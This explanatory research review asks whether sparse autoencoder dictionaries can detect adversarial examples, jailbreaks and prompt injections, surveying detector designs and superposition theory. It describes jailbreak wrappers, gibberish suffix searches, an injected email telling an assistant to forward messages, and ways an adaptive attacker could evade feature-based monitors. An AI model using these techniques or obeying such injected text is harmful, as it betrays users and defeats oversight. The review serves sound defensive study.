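# Can sparse feature dictionaries detect inputs crafted to manipulate a model?

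## Crafted inputs, internal activations and sparse feature dictionaries

A neural network processes an image or a passage of text through a series of layers, each of which computes long lists of numbers (activations) that mean little to a person. A sparse feature dictionary rewrites those numbers as a short list of active features, many of which a person can name. For example, one feature may respond to text about food and another to a particular turn of phrase. Researchers developed these dictionaries to study how language models work, and some now also use them as detectors. They reason that an input designed to manipulate a model has to change something inside the model to work, and that the change may show up among the features even where the input looks harmless.

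### Crafted inputs

A crafted input is an input designed to make a model behave in a way its operator or user does not want. The term covers adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injections.

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model errs, although a person would judge it unchanged. For instance, slightly altering a picture of a stop sign can make an image classifier label it a speed limit sign. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives this example. The NIST definition is somewhat broader than the one used here because it includes any modified input that causes a model to misbehave, whether or not a person could see the modification.

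A jailbreak is a prompt built to make a model comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) gives "Tell me how to build a bomb" as an example of such a request and divides jailbreaks by what they do to it. Wrapper attacks leave the request intact and embed it in a template, such as a role-play script in which the model plays a character without rules. Rewriter attacks paraphrase the request, often with the help of another language model. An attacker with access to a model's weights can also create a jailbreak by searching automatically for a string of characters that makes the reply begin with "Sure". The resulting string usually looks like gibberish.

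In a prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows it as if it came from the user. For example, an email might tell an assistant that is summarising someone's inbox to forward the other messages to an outside address. The attack is possible because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection, and reserve "direct" for attacks in which a user types instructions meant to override the application designer's.

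These differences matter to anyone building a detector. People cannot see the change in a perturbed image, so looking at the image does not help. A jailbreak is visible as readable or garbled text. An injection may be an ordinary sentence, such as "forward this to Anna", that appears in an email and did not come from the user. Its content may not distinguish it from harmless text, so a detector would have to use its source or how the model treats it. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in an injection.

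### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vision model splits an image into patches. For each token or patch, each layer computes a vector of numbers, and that vector is the activation. Most dictionaries for language models work on one particular series of activations. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, every layer takes its input from a running vector and adds its own output back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. At any depth it is simply the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far:

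h = (initial vector) + (output of layer 1) + … + (output of the latest layer)

Each layer's output stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it. A detector that reads the stream at one middle layer can therefore pick up much of what the earlier layers computed, but nothing from later layers.

The residual stream has a few hundred dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Its individual numbers rarely correspond to anything a person would recognise. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out the usual working assumption that a feature (a property of the input that the network represents) corresponds to a *direction* in this space. An activation is then a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is present. Networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the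 directions overlap. Interpreting an activation requires finding these directions first.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The standard tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. It takes an activation h with d numbers and produces a vector z with F numbers, where F is much larger than d and almost all the entries of z are zero. It then tries to rebuild h from z. In the notation of Assogba and colleagues:

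z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each row of the encoder matrix W_enc is a pattern for one feature. Multiplying the row by the activation h measures how well h matches that pattern, the bias b_enc shifts the result up or down, and the function σ sets weak matches to zero. The nonzero entries of z are the strengths of the active features. Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is the direction of one feature, so ĥ is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant b_dec. The reconstruction error is the difference h − ĥ.

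Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make a loss as small as possible over millions or billions of tokens. In its basic form the loss is

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared error rewards faithful reconstruction. The second term, the L1 penalty, adds up the strengths of all active features and so rewards using few of them. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* why both terms are necessary. Without the penalty, the SAE could reproduce activations without separating them into meaningful parts, and if λ is too large, it discards information. Neither term depends on whether an input is an attack, so if a jailbreak changes the activation only slightly, the SAE can leave that change out of the dictionary with almost no increase in loss.

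SAEs differ mainly in the activation function σ. The older design uses ReLU, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero, together with the L1 penalty, so the number of active features varies between inputs. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaced ReLU with TopK, which keeps the k largest values and discards the rest. Since k fixes the number of active features, the loss needs no L1 penalty and is the squared error alone. Dropping the penalty also avoids its side effect of shrinking every feature's strength toward zero. At the same level of sparsity, TopK dictionaries rebuilt activations more accurately than ReLU ones.

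Gao and colleagues then trained a TopK dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4's activations, but even this dictionary failed to capture much of what they contained. When GPT-4 ran on the rebuilt activations instead of the real ones, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

### Names are hypotheses

An SAE's features are numbered but not named. According to *DECODE* (2026), a paper on failures of automatic naming, typical dictionaries have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, so nobody labels them by hand. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes the usual procedure. Researchers collect texts on which a feature is active, ask a language model to describe what the texts have in common, and test whether another model can use the description to predict where the feature will be active in new text. Another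 method is to list the words that the feature's direction makes more likely in the model's output. Shu and colleagues show a feature for which the two methods agree. It is active on a passage about cooking starch, and it makes the words "food", "Foods" and "products" more likely.

A feature's description often doesn't fully match when the feature is active. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats every description as a hypothesis to be tested on fresh examples and on near misses that should leave the feature inactive. Skipping the near misses lets vague descriptions pass. Gao and colleagues recall a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the description "stop" earned a high score. A feature may also track a concept but stay inactive on arbitrary exceptions, where some other feature is active instead.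 *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines another problem, that one description may fit many features.

Some feature descriptions score poorly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested descriptions of the 100 most important features in a dictionary for Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the descriptions scored 0.551 when one model wrote them and another judged them, and 0.669 when the models swapped roles. Excluding the most dominant direction of the activations from the dictionary raised the scores to 0.732 and 0.743.

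A feature with the label "attempt to bypass rules" may well be inactive on half of all jailbreaks and active on crime novels. Only testing on labelled inputs can show how well it detects jailbreaks. A feature can also be useful for detection even if nobody has found a good name for it.

### Three ways to build a detector

The simplest design monitors a short list of selected features. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) applies it to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Its method, SAEgis, uses a TopK dictionary of 32,768 features, 64 of them active at a time, and passes both clean and attacked images through the model. It gives each feature a score that rises with the feature's peak strength and the number of image tokens on which it is active. The 256 features whose average score rises most under attack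 form the watchlist. For a new image, SAEgis counts the active watchlist features per token and flags the image if the count exceeds a threshold that only 2% of clean images exceed. This count can vary even though the total number of active features in a TopK dictionary is fixed. *ConceptGuard* (2025) applies the same idea to text, with a guardrail built on selected jailbreak concepts.

A second design trains a classifier on all the features, and the training determines which ones count. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature's strength by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The training data come from a pool of 900 harmful and 900 benign prompts, and a penalty drives most of the weights to zero, so the final detector uses relatively few features. However, the labels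 record whether a prompt is harmful, which is different from whether it is crafted. A blunt request for bomb instructions is harmful but involves no trickery, while an injected instruction to forward an email would look benign to such a classifier.

Both designs need examples of attacks. The remaining one scores how unusual the whole pattern of features is, and needs only ordinary inputs. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, call their version an energy score:

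E = ‖h − ĥ‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

Here s is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which feature i was active. The left-hand term grows when the dictionary reconstructs the activation poorly, and the sum grows when rare features are active. Using natural logarithms, a feature that appeared once in a thousand training examples adds 6.9 times its strength, and one that appeared in half of them adds nothing.

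Suresh and colleagues used only dictionaries with an L1 penalty because they expected strange inputs to activate more features. A TopK dictionary fixes the number of active features, so it would have hidden any increase. TopK dictionaries can still be used for other scores of this kind. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses one to recognise inputs unlike the training data. The harder problem is that most unusual inputs are harmless. For example, typing errors also raise the number of active features.

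### Measuring a detector

The obvious alternative to a dictionary-based detector is a dense probe, a simple classifier, usually linear, trained directly on the activation h. It can be the same logistic regression as before, with d weights instead of F. It takes very little compute to run, and it uses the whole activation, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

A detector scores each input and flags those above a threshold that an operator chooses. Recall is the share of crafted inputs that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random crafted input above a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

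AUROC is convenient for comparisons but can overstate how useful a detector is, because it includes performance at false positive rates no operator would accept. Crafted inputs are rare in most traffic. Suppose one input in a thousand is crafted, and a detector has 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate. Out of a million inputs, it catches 900 of the 1,000 crafted ones but also flags 19,980 ordinary ones, or about 22 false alarms for every crafted input it catches.

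### The question in testable form

Whether sparse feature dictionaries can detect crafted inputs breaks down into four questions that an experiment can answer.

1. **Does the attack leave a trace in the features?** It may instead fall into the reconstruction error, or show up only in layers after the one the dictionary covers.
2. **Does the trace generalise to new attacks?** A detector fitted to one role-play script may have learned the script. The natural test is to select features with one attack and measure recall on another, as the SAEgis experiments do when they go from an older image attack to two stronger ones.
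3. **Does the dictionary beat a dense probe?** Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had a reason to expect so: a probe restricted to a few meaningful features should be less prone to latch on to accidental patterns in its training data. Published results conflict. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, found that SAE features outperformed the model's raw hidden states on safety-related classification, while Rahman, in *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?*, found probes on raw activations ahead on all four models tested.
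4. **Does the trace survive an adaptive attacker?** Such an attacker knows the detector and designs inputs with it in mind, for instance by searching for a jailbreak that also keeps the watchlist features inactive. Vassilev and colleagues want the researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, and observe that many defences look very powerful until somebody does.

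## What an attack changes inside a network

Two explanations of adversarial examples matter most for detection. In the first, the attacker adds a faint pattern that really does predict the wrong class, of a kind the model learned to use in training. In the second, the model makes small errors because it stores more features than it has dimensions, and the attacker combines many of these errors. A monitor would have to look for different things in each case, because the first attack makes the model detect a pattern that is in the input, while the second makes it register a feature that is absent. Nearly all the evidence comes from image classifiers and small artificial networks. It applies less directly to plain-language jailbreaks and injections, which are not small changes to a harmless input.

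### Non-robust features

Training rewards an image classifier for accuracy and nothing else, so the classifier will use any pattern that predicts the label, visible to people or not. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, built an explanation on this observation. They define a feature more broadly than as a direction in activation space: it is any function f that assigns a number to an input x. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if its value tends to agree in sign with the label:

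E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

Here E is the average over the data. The feature is *robustly* useful if the agreement survives the worst change δ that the attacker may make:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature predicts the right answer on ordinary images, but a small change to the image can flip that prediction.

Ilyas and colleagues showed that such features exist in real data using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They picked a random target class for each training image, perturbed the image slightly until a standard classifier assigned it to that class, and changed its label to match. To a person, the resulting dataset looks badly mislabelled, and a picture of a dog may be labelled "cat". A new classifier trained from scratch on these images reached 63.3% accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, compared with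 95.3% for ordinary training and 10% for guessing. Almost nothing except the perturbations connected the training images to their labels, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also help to classify clean photographs.

In a harder version of the experiment, Ilyas and colleagues gave every class one fixed target, so that, say, all perturbed dogs were labelled "cat". This addresses the possibility that the perturbations slightly strengthened the visible features of the target class and that the new classifier learned from those. A classifier that relied on what dogs visibly look like would call every clean dog a cat and score close to zero, but the new classifier scored 43.7%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the scores were 87.9% in the original version and 64.4% in the harder one.

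The same idea explains transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to fool others. Models trained on similar data should learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the mislabelled images, and the original model's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from those images.

It is less clear that these patterns are features of the world. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built one set of images that contained only non-robust features and another that contained only robust ones. They trained models on each set by four methods, three of which need no labels (for example, filling in hidden parts of an image), and measured how well a linear classifier could use what each model had learned. Under the least favourable method, models trained on the robust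 images retained 79% of the accuracy obtained with the original CIFAR-10 images, and models trained on the non-robust images retained 31%. Adversarial examples also transferred well between architectures trained with labels but poorly between training methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts particular to one way of training. This weakens the claim that the data alone explain adversarial examples, but the mislabelling result still holds for classifiers trained with labels. Ilyas and colleagues also allow for other causes. They cite another researcher's adversarial examples, which use no non-robust features and from which a new classifier learns nothing useful.

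Under this explanation, non-robust features are present in ordinary images, so a dictionary trained on ordinary activations may well include them. An attack would then activate features that are normal for the target class, and a person might see nothing in common among the images that activate them most. A monitor that tracks only features with clear names would miss the ones that matter. Ilyas and colleagues similarly conclude that as long as models rely on such features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

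### Interference between overlapping features

The other explanation starts from superposition, the overlap between the directions a network uses to represent features. A space with d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, and networks routinely need more, so some of them overlap. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, distinguishes 1,000 classes using activations with 512 dimensions, and the language model Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 possible next tokens using 4,096.

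The cost of overlap follows from a short calculation. As before, treat an activation as a sum of feature directions v_i, here each of length 1, with strengths a_i:

h = Σ a_i v_i

To find out how strongly feature j is present, a later layer (or the encoder of an SAE) can take the dot product of h with v_j. Since v_j · v_j = 1, the result is

v_j · h = a_j + Σ a_i (v_j · v_i), summing over all i other than j

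The term a_j is the correct answer. The sum is interference, a false signal from other features whose directions overlap with v_j.

On natural data the interference stays small because features are sparse. A photograph of a dog contains no text, wheels or buildings, so most of the a_i are zero and only a few terms remain in the sum. High-dimensional spaces also have room for very many nearly perpendicular directions, which keeps each overlap small. Positive and negative overlaps partly cancel, and a negative bias or a threshold removes most of what is left. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), shows how effective this filtering can be with an example in which two features share a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while any purely linear decoder leaves at least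 half of each feature's variance unexplained.

Training reduces the average loss on the training set, so the network learns to tolerate the combinations of features that occur there. Nothing guarantees that it will tolerate other combinations. An attacker can choose one that never occurs in the training set, in which every active feature overlaps with the target in the same direction.

### A worked example

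Suppose a target feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 20 other features, which are perpendicular to one another. The network treats the target as present when its readout exceeds 0.5. The target is absent from both of the following inputs.

A natural input contains two of the 20 features at strength 1, so the target's readout is 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.2, well below the threshold. A crafted input contains all 20 at strength 0.3, which raises the readout to 20 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.6, and the network responds as if the target were present. The crafted activation is slightly shorter than the natural one (√(20 × 0.3²) = 1.34, compared with √2 = 1.41), so a monitor that flags unusually large activations would miss it.

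When n of these features are active at equal strength, they produce a false readout of 0.1 × √n per unit of activation length. That is 0.14 for two features and 0.45 for twenty, so an attacker gains by spreading activation of a fixed length over as many features as possible, and no single feature has to be conspicuous.

Now suppose a dictionary has learned all 21 directions correctly. It takes the dot product of h with each direction, keeps the values above a threshold and rebuilds the activation from them. What it reports depends heavily on the threshold:

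| | Natural input | Crafted input |
|---|---|---|
| Features really present | 2, at strength 1 | 20, at strength 0.3 |
| Length of the activation | 1.41 | 1.34 |
| Reported with threshold 0.5 | the 2 real features | only the target, which is absent |
| Share of squared length not rebuilt | 0% | 80% |
| Reported with threshold 0.25 | the 2 real features | the 20 real features and the target |
| Share of squared length not rebuilt | 0% | 20% |

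With the high threshold, the dictionary shows a false concept and misses the cause, so an analyst who trusted it would conclude that the input was about the target. The only sign of a problem is the reconstruction error. The low threshold shows 20 weak activations alongside the false one, and the number of active features rises from 2 to 21. Real dictionaries pick up far more noise at low thresholds than this one, so these weak activations may be hard to distinguish from background noise.

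The dictionary's directions are exactly right, so poor training didn't cause its mistake. An SAE's encoder computes each match separately, so it can't detect that the 20 features already account for the target's readout. Methods that fit all features jointly can detect this. According to Shi and colleagues, they can also recover features from far fewer dimensions than a single linear map needs. But their guarantees still depend on sparsity, which the attacker breaks.

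### Tests in small networks

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues tested the link between superposition and attacks using the small artificial networks from their toy-model study. Each network is trained to compress a list of feature values into fewer dimensions and then rebuild it. Without superposition, the output for the first feature depends on the inputs with weights (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, the weights are more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where each ε is the overlap between the first feature and another. An attacker can change the first output by adding a small amount to every other input, with signs that match the weights.

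Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to attacks that changed inputs by up to a tenth of the average input length more than tripled as superposition formed. This vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. More training data would not necessarily help, since superposition can remain the best strategy for sparse features even with unlimited data. The researchers were reluctant to say how much of the vulnerability in real networks comes from superposition, and noted that there are good explanations that don't involve it.

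Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended this idea by training 30 networks that each compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions. They varied how often each feature was present, from always to one time in ten. Rarer features led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack. Their attack added a little random noise to the input, then took one step in the direction that most increased the error, which is a more standard method than the one Elhage and colleagues used.

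Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by changing the data, so their networks also received different inputs. They argue that this difference should have hidden the effect rather than created it, because when fewer features are active, more of the network's ReLUs output zero and an attacker has fewer ways to influence the output.

However, Gorton and Lewis found that vulnerability dropped when the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs, two to a dimension, even though this is a form of superposition. They do not explain the drop, but the worked example suggests a reason. In that arrangement each feature overlaps with only one other, so there are no small contributions to add up. If this is right, vulnerability depends on the pattern of overlaps as well as the number of features per dimension.

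Gorton and Lewis also found that, in an ordinary network, clean inputs activated a few features with little overlap, while crafted ones activated many overlapping features at once, as in the worked example. Adversarial training reduced superposition in these networks, although *Superposition as Lossy Compression* reports that it can also increase the number of features a network effectively uses.

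If perturbations work by weakly activating many useful features, a classifier trained on those perturbations, as in the mislabelling experiment, could learn something about those features. The experiment therefore does not establish which of the two explanations is correct, and both could be true of the same attack.

### Predicting the attack from the geometry

If attackers exploit interference, it should be possible to calculate the best attack from the overlaps. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, did this for an artificial classification task. Each input is a list of numbers, most of them zero, and each number counts as evidence for one class. The right answer is the class with the largest total. Because this rule is explicit, Stevinson and colleagues could recompute the right answer after every attack.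 They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the right answer.

The network has two linear steps. An encoder W_e compresses the input x into an activation h = W_e x with fewer dimensions than there are classes. A second matrix then gives each class c a score z_c = w_c · h, where w_c is the direction along which the network reads evidence for that class. Suppose an attacker wants to move an input from source class s to target class t by adding a perturbation δ. The gap between the two scores, z_t − z_s, changes by

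(w_t − w_s) · W_e δ = δ · W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

For a perturbation of fixed length, this dot product is largest when δ points the same way as the other vector. The best perturbation is therefore

δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

This is Proposition 1 of the paper. In the trained networks, the encoder wrote evidence for each class in roughly the same direction that the network used to read it. The attack therefore changes the evidence for any class i in proportion to w_i · (w_t − w_s). This product is zero for every class except the source and the target if all class directions are perpendicular. If they overlap, the attack also changes the evidence for other classes.

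In an example from the paper's appendix, two networks have the same number of dimensions and classes, but an attack from class 1 to class 2 affects them quite differently because their vectors are arranged differently. Both networks have w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1). In the first, w₃ = (1, 1)/√2 and the formula gives 0 for class 3, so the attack does not change the evidence for class 3. In the second, w₃ = (1, −1)/√2 and the formula gives −√2, so the attack reduces the evidence for class 3 by more than it raises the evidence for class 2.

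Stevinson and colleagues compared the formula with perturbations found by projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack. PGD repeatedly moves the input in the direction that most increases the model's loss, and pulls it back whenever the total change exceeds a limit. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with 0.00 for random directions.

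These figures are less impressive than they look because, in a linear network, the vector in Proposition 1 is the direction that most increases the gap between two scores, so an attack that follows gradients could hardly find anything else. A version with a ReLU gave almost the same results, but the ReLU acted only on the outputs. Attacks without access to gradients are a fairer test. One of these, Square Attack, still reached 0.55 in the largest setting.

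Changing the amount of superposition gives stronger evidence. When the activation had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts at each attack size produced no successful adversarial example. Any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the right answer. Stevinson and colleagues also held the number of dimensions fixed and added classes. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. With five dimensions, it fell from 92.0% for five classes to 33.5% for twenty. The networks without superposition still fell short of 100%, perhaps because they had misclassified some inputs before the attack. As expected, when one class direction was forced to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes left that class's inputs untouched.

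### Why attacks transfer

Proposition 1 also predicts that an attack on one network will fool another if their features have the same arrangement, up to a rotation. The best perturbation depends only on dot products between feature directions, and rotating all the directions together does not change those products, so the two networks share the same best attacks.

To test this, Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting points on three kinds of data. When the inputs were independent of one another, each network arranged its classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between networks. When classes tended to appear in pairs, the arrangements were more alike and 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours often appeared together, almost no variation in arrangement was possible, and 98% transferred.

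Ilyas and colleagues attribute the transfer of attacks between networks to shared features, and this explanation adds that the arrangement of those features also matters. Even when two networks represent exactly the same features, each resists attacks crafted against the other if they arrange the features differently, because a perturbation whose effects add up in one network can partly cancel out in the other.

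There is some evidence that language models share patterns of interference too. *Signal in the Noise* (Gong et al., 2026) found such patterns in two small models and derived interventions from them. These interventions also shifted the behaviour of larger models, including Llama 3.1 70B, in predictable ways without access to their internals. An attacker might therefore be able to study interference in a small open model and exploit it in a closed one.

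### Image classifiers and the limits of the explanation

Stevinson and colleagues then tested real images, mainly with 12-layer vision transformers. They inserted a narrow layer, or bottleneck, just before the classifier's output and varied its width. For each successful attack, they measured how strongly the perturbation pushed the image toward each class and compared this with the push predicted by the overlaps between class directions. They excluded the source and target classes because those would have matched trivially.

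On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between the two was 0.89 when the bottleneck had two dimensions. For example, an attack that changed the model's label from "truck" to "car" also pushed the image toward "ship" and away from "horse", as expected from the geometry. The correlation fell steadily as the bottleneck widened, to 0.16 at ten dimensions. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it fell from 0.61 to 0.34. The narrowest bottleneck also reduced the vision transformer's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images to 59%, which might have distorted the result. But ResNet-50, another architecture, showed the same trend (0.80 to 0.33) while its accuracy never dropped below 94%.

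This also happens in networks without an artificial bottleneck. Weight decay, a common technique that keeps a network's weights small, pushes activations into fewer dimensions. As Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, the number of dimensions that CIFAR-10 activations effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

These correlations describe the shape of successful attacks but do not show that interference causes them to succeed, and another result in the same paper suggests that it often doesn't. Between the narrowest and widest bottlenecks, average overlap between the vision transformer's class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 images under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose from 50% to 77% over the same range, so Stevinson and colleagues argue that adversarial vulnerability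 isn't just a symptom of too little capacity. That seems right, but the result also means that removing most of the overlap at the output did not protect the network. The remaining weakness may come from overlapping features in earlier layers, which the experiment did not control, or from something else, such as non-robust features.

The evidence supports the claim that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable. In artificial tasks, adding superposition creates adversarial examples and removing it eliminates them. Nobody has shown that it is necessary, or how large a share of attacks on real networks it explains. Gorton and Lewis suspect that it is the main cause, but say they cannot directly change superposition in a real model and measure the effect on robustness. Stevinson and colleagues expect its role to vary, because an attacker will use whichever weakness requires the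 smallest change to the input.

### Where a monitor could find the trace

A monitor that uses a dictionary only has to find some difference between crafted and ordinary inputs, whichever explanation is correct. That difference could be in any of three places.

The difference may lie in the dictionary's features. The attack might activate features that ordinary inputs rarely activate, or an unusually large number of common ones, as with the low threshold in the worked example. Stevinson and colleagues expect that attacks based on interference will usually produce combinations of features that natural data never produce. Watchlists, classifiers trained on features and scores for unusual feature patterns all depend on a difference of this kind. The most strongly active feature may be the false target, and the signs of the attack may be many weak, unrelated features that no one would think to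 put on a watchlist.

The difference may instead be in the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. With the high threshold, 80% of the crafted activation's squared length ended up in the reconstruction error. The same can happen when the dictionary lacks a direction because activations vary too little along it in ordinary data to matter in training. A list of active features will not reveal such an attack, however accurate their labels are. The size of the reconstruction error might reveal it, and so might a dense probe, which reads the whole activation.

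Attacks are hardest to detect when they activate an ordinary combination of features, with each feature common, the number of active features normal and the activation well reconstructed by the dictionary. We would expect this for images if the explanation based on non-robust features is right. If the perturbation adds real signals of the class "car", the activations in later layers may resemble those of any other car, and only a comparison with the picture itself would reveal the attack. Prompt injections worded like legitimate requests can also produce ordinary combinations of features. If a crafted input and an ordinary one produce the same activation at some layer, no detector that reads only that layer can separate them, whether it uses a dictionary or a dense probe.

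The same attack can fall into different cases depending on the threshold and the layer examined. In the worked example, raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.5 moves the attack from the features to the reconstruction error. According to a note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of reports on interpretability, superposition affects the connections between layers as well as the features within them. When two neighbouring layers both store overlapping features, some of the weights between them link unrelated features. An attacker could exploit these links using features that are really present in the input and look harmless at the monitored layer, so that the false concept appears only in the next layer.

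## How robust training and sparse reconstruction change vulnerability

If attacks work through non-robust features and interference, a network with less of both should be harder to attack. Its features might also be easier to interpret, which would help a monitor. Some researchers have tried to reduce these weaknesses by retraining networks on attacked inputs. Others leave the weights unchanged and pass the activations through a dictionary while the model runs.

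### Adversarial training and its cost

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L on the training data small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

For a training example x with label y, the inner maximum is the loss under the most damaging change δ of size at most ε. Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it with a few steps of an attack such as PGD, which find a damaging δ for the current weights. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on x + δ. Many versions add the loss on the unchanged example, with a factor α that sets the balance between the two losses.

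Models trained this way are much harder to fool, but they make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. One explanation is that the network has to stop relying on non-robust features, which help with clean images. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) also cites Tsipras and colleagues, who showed that accuracy and robustness inherently conflict for some kinds of data.

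*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers from a public leaderboard with ordinarily trained models of the same or a similar architecture. The average loss of accuracy on clean images ranged from 3.5 percentage points in one CIFAR-10 category to 17.5 on CIFAR-100, and was 8.5 on ImageNet. About half the comparisons used a similar architecture rather than the same one. With exact matches only, the range was 4.0 to 14.0 points. On average, the robust ImageNet models classified 73% of clean images correctly but only 47% of attacked ones, so a detector would still have many successful attacks to find.

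### Effects on superposition

Gorton and Lewis adversarially trained their toy networks, giving equal weight to clean and attacked inputs. For the same data, the robust networks had fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable. They mapped interference in one pair of networks, and the robust one had about half as much on average. This experiment avoids a weakness of their earlier one, in which networks with different amounts of superposition also received different data.

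Gorton and Lewis's informal explanation is that ordinary training keeps interference low on average over natural inputs, whereas adversarial training reduces the worst interference an attacker can cause. However, the robust networks were often even harder to attack than expected from their level of superposition, which again suggests that the arrangement of the overlaps matters.

In the same experiment, attacked inputs activated about as few features as clean inputs in the robust network, but not in the ordinary one. If larger models behave the same way, a monitor that counts active features will work worst on the models that are hardest to attack.

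Larger networks do not always lose features under adversarial training. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* estimates the number of "effective features" in a layer from an SAE's output. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total strength of all features over many inputs, then

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four equally used features give F = 4. If one of them accounts for 97% of the total strength and the others for 1% each, F is 1.2.

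Adversarial training raised F by up to 100% on two-class problems and cut it by up to 60% on ten-class problems. Wide networks tended to gain effective features and narrow ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the deepest layers increased up to fourfold. The paper's explanation is that networks add defensive features if they have spare capacity and otherwise have to drop features.

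F measures how evenly activity is spread over a dictionary's features, not how much the features' directions overlap, so a higher F need not mean more interference. Still, the result shows that robust training does not always leave a monitor with fewer features to track.

### Better reconstruction is indirect evidence

The true features of a real classifier are unknown, so Gorton and Lewis used an SAE's reconstruction error as a proxy for superposition. They took ResNet18 classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against perturbations of size 0 (ordinary training), 1, 3 and 5. They then trained dictionaries on the output of each of the network's four main stages, rescaling the activations first so that differences in scale would not distort the comparison. Dictionaries with 8, 16 or 32 active features reconstructed the activations of more robust classifiers more accurately.

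Superposition should make reconstruction harder. If a network packs more features into the same space, the dictionary has more features to learn and more of them are active on each image. Closer packing also makes the dictionary more likely to mistake one feature for another or leave out weak ones. Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of any change to the model other than less superposition that would lower the error.

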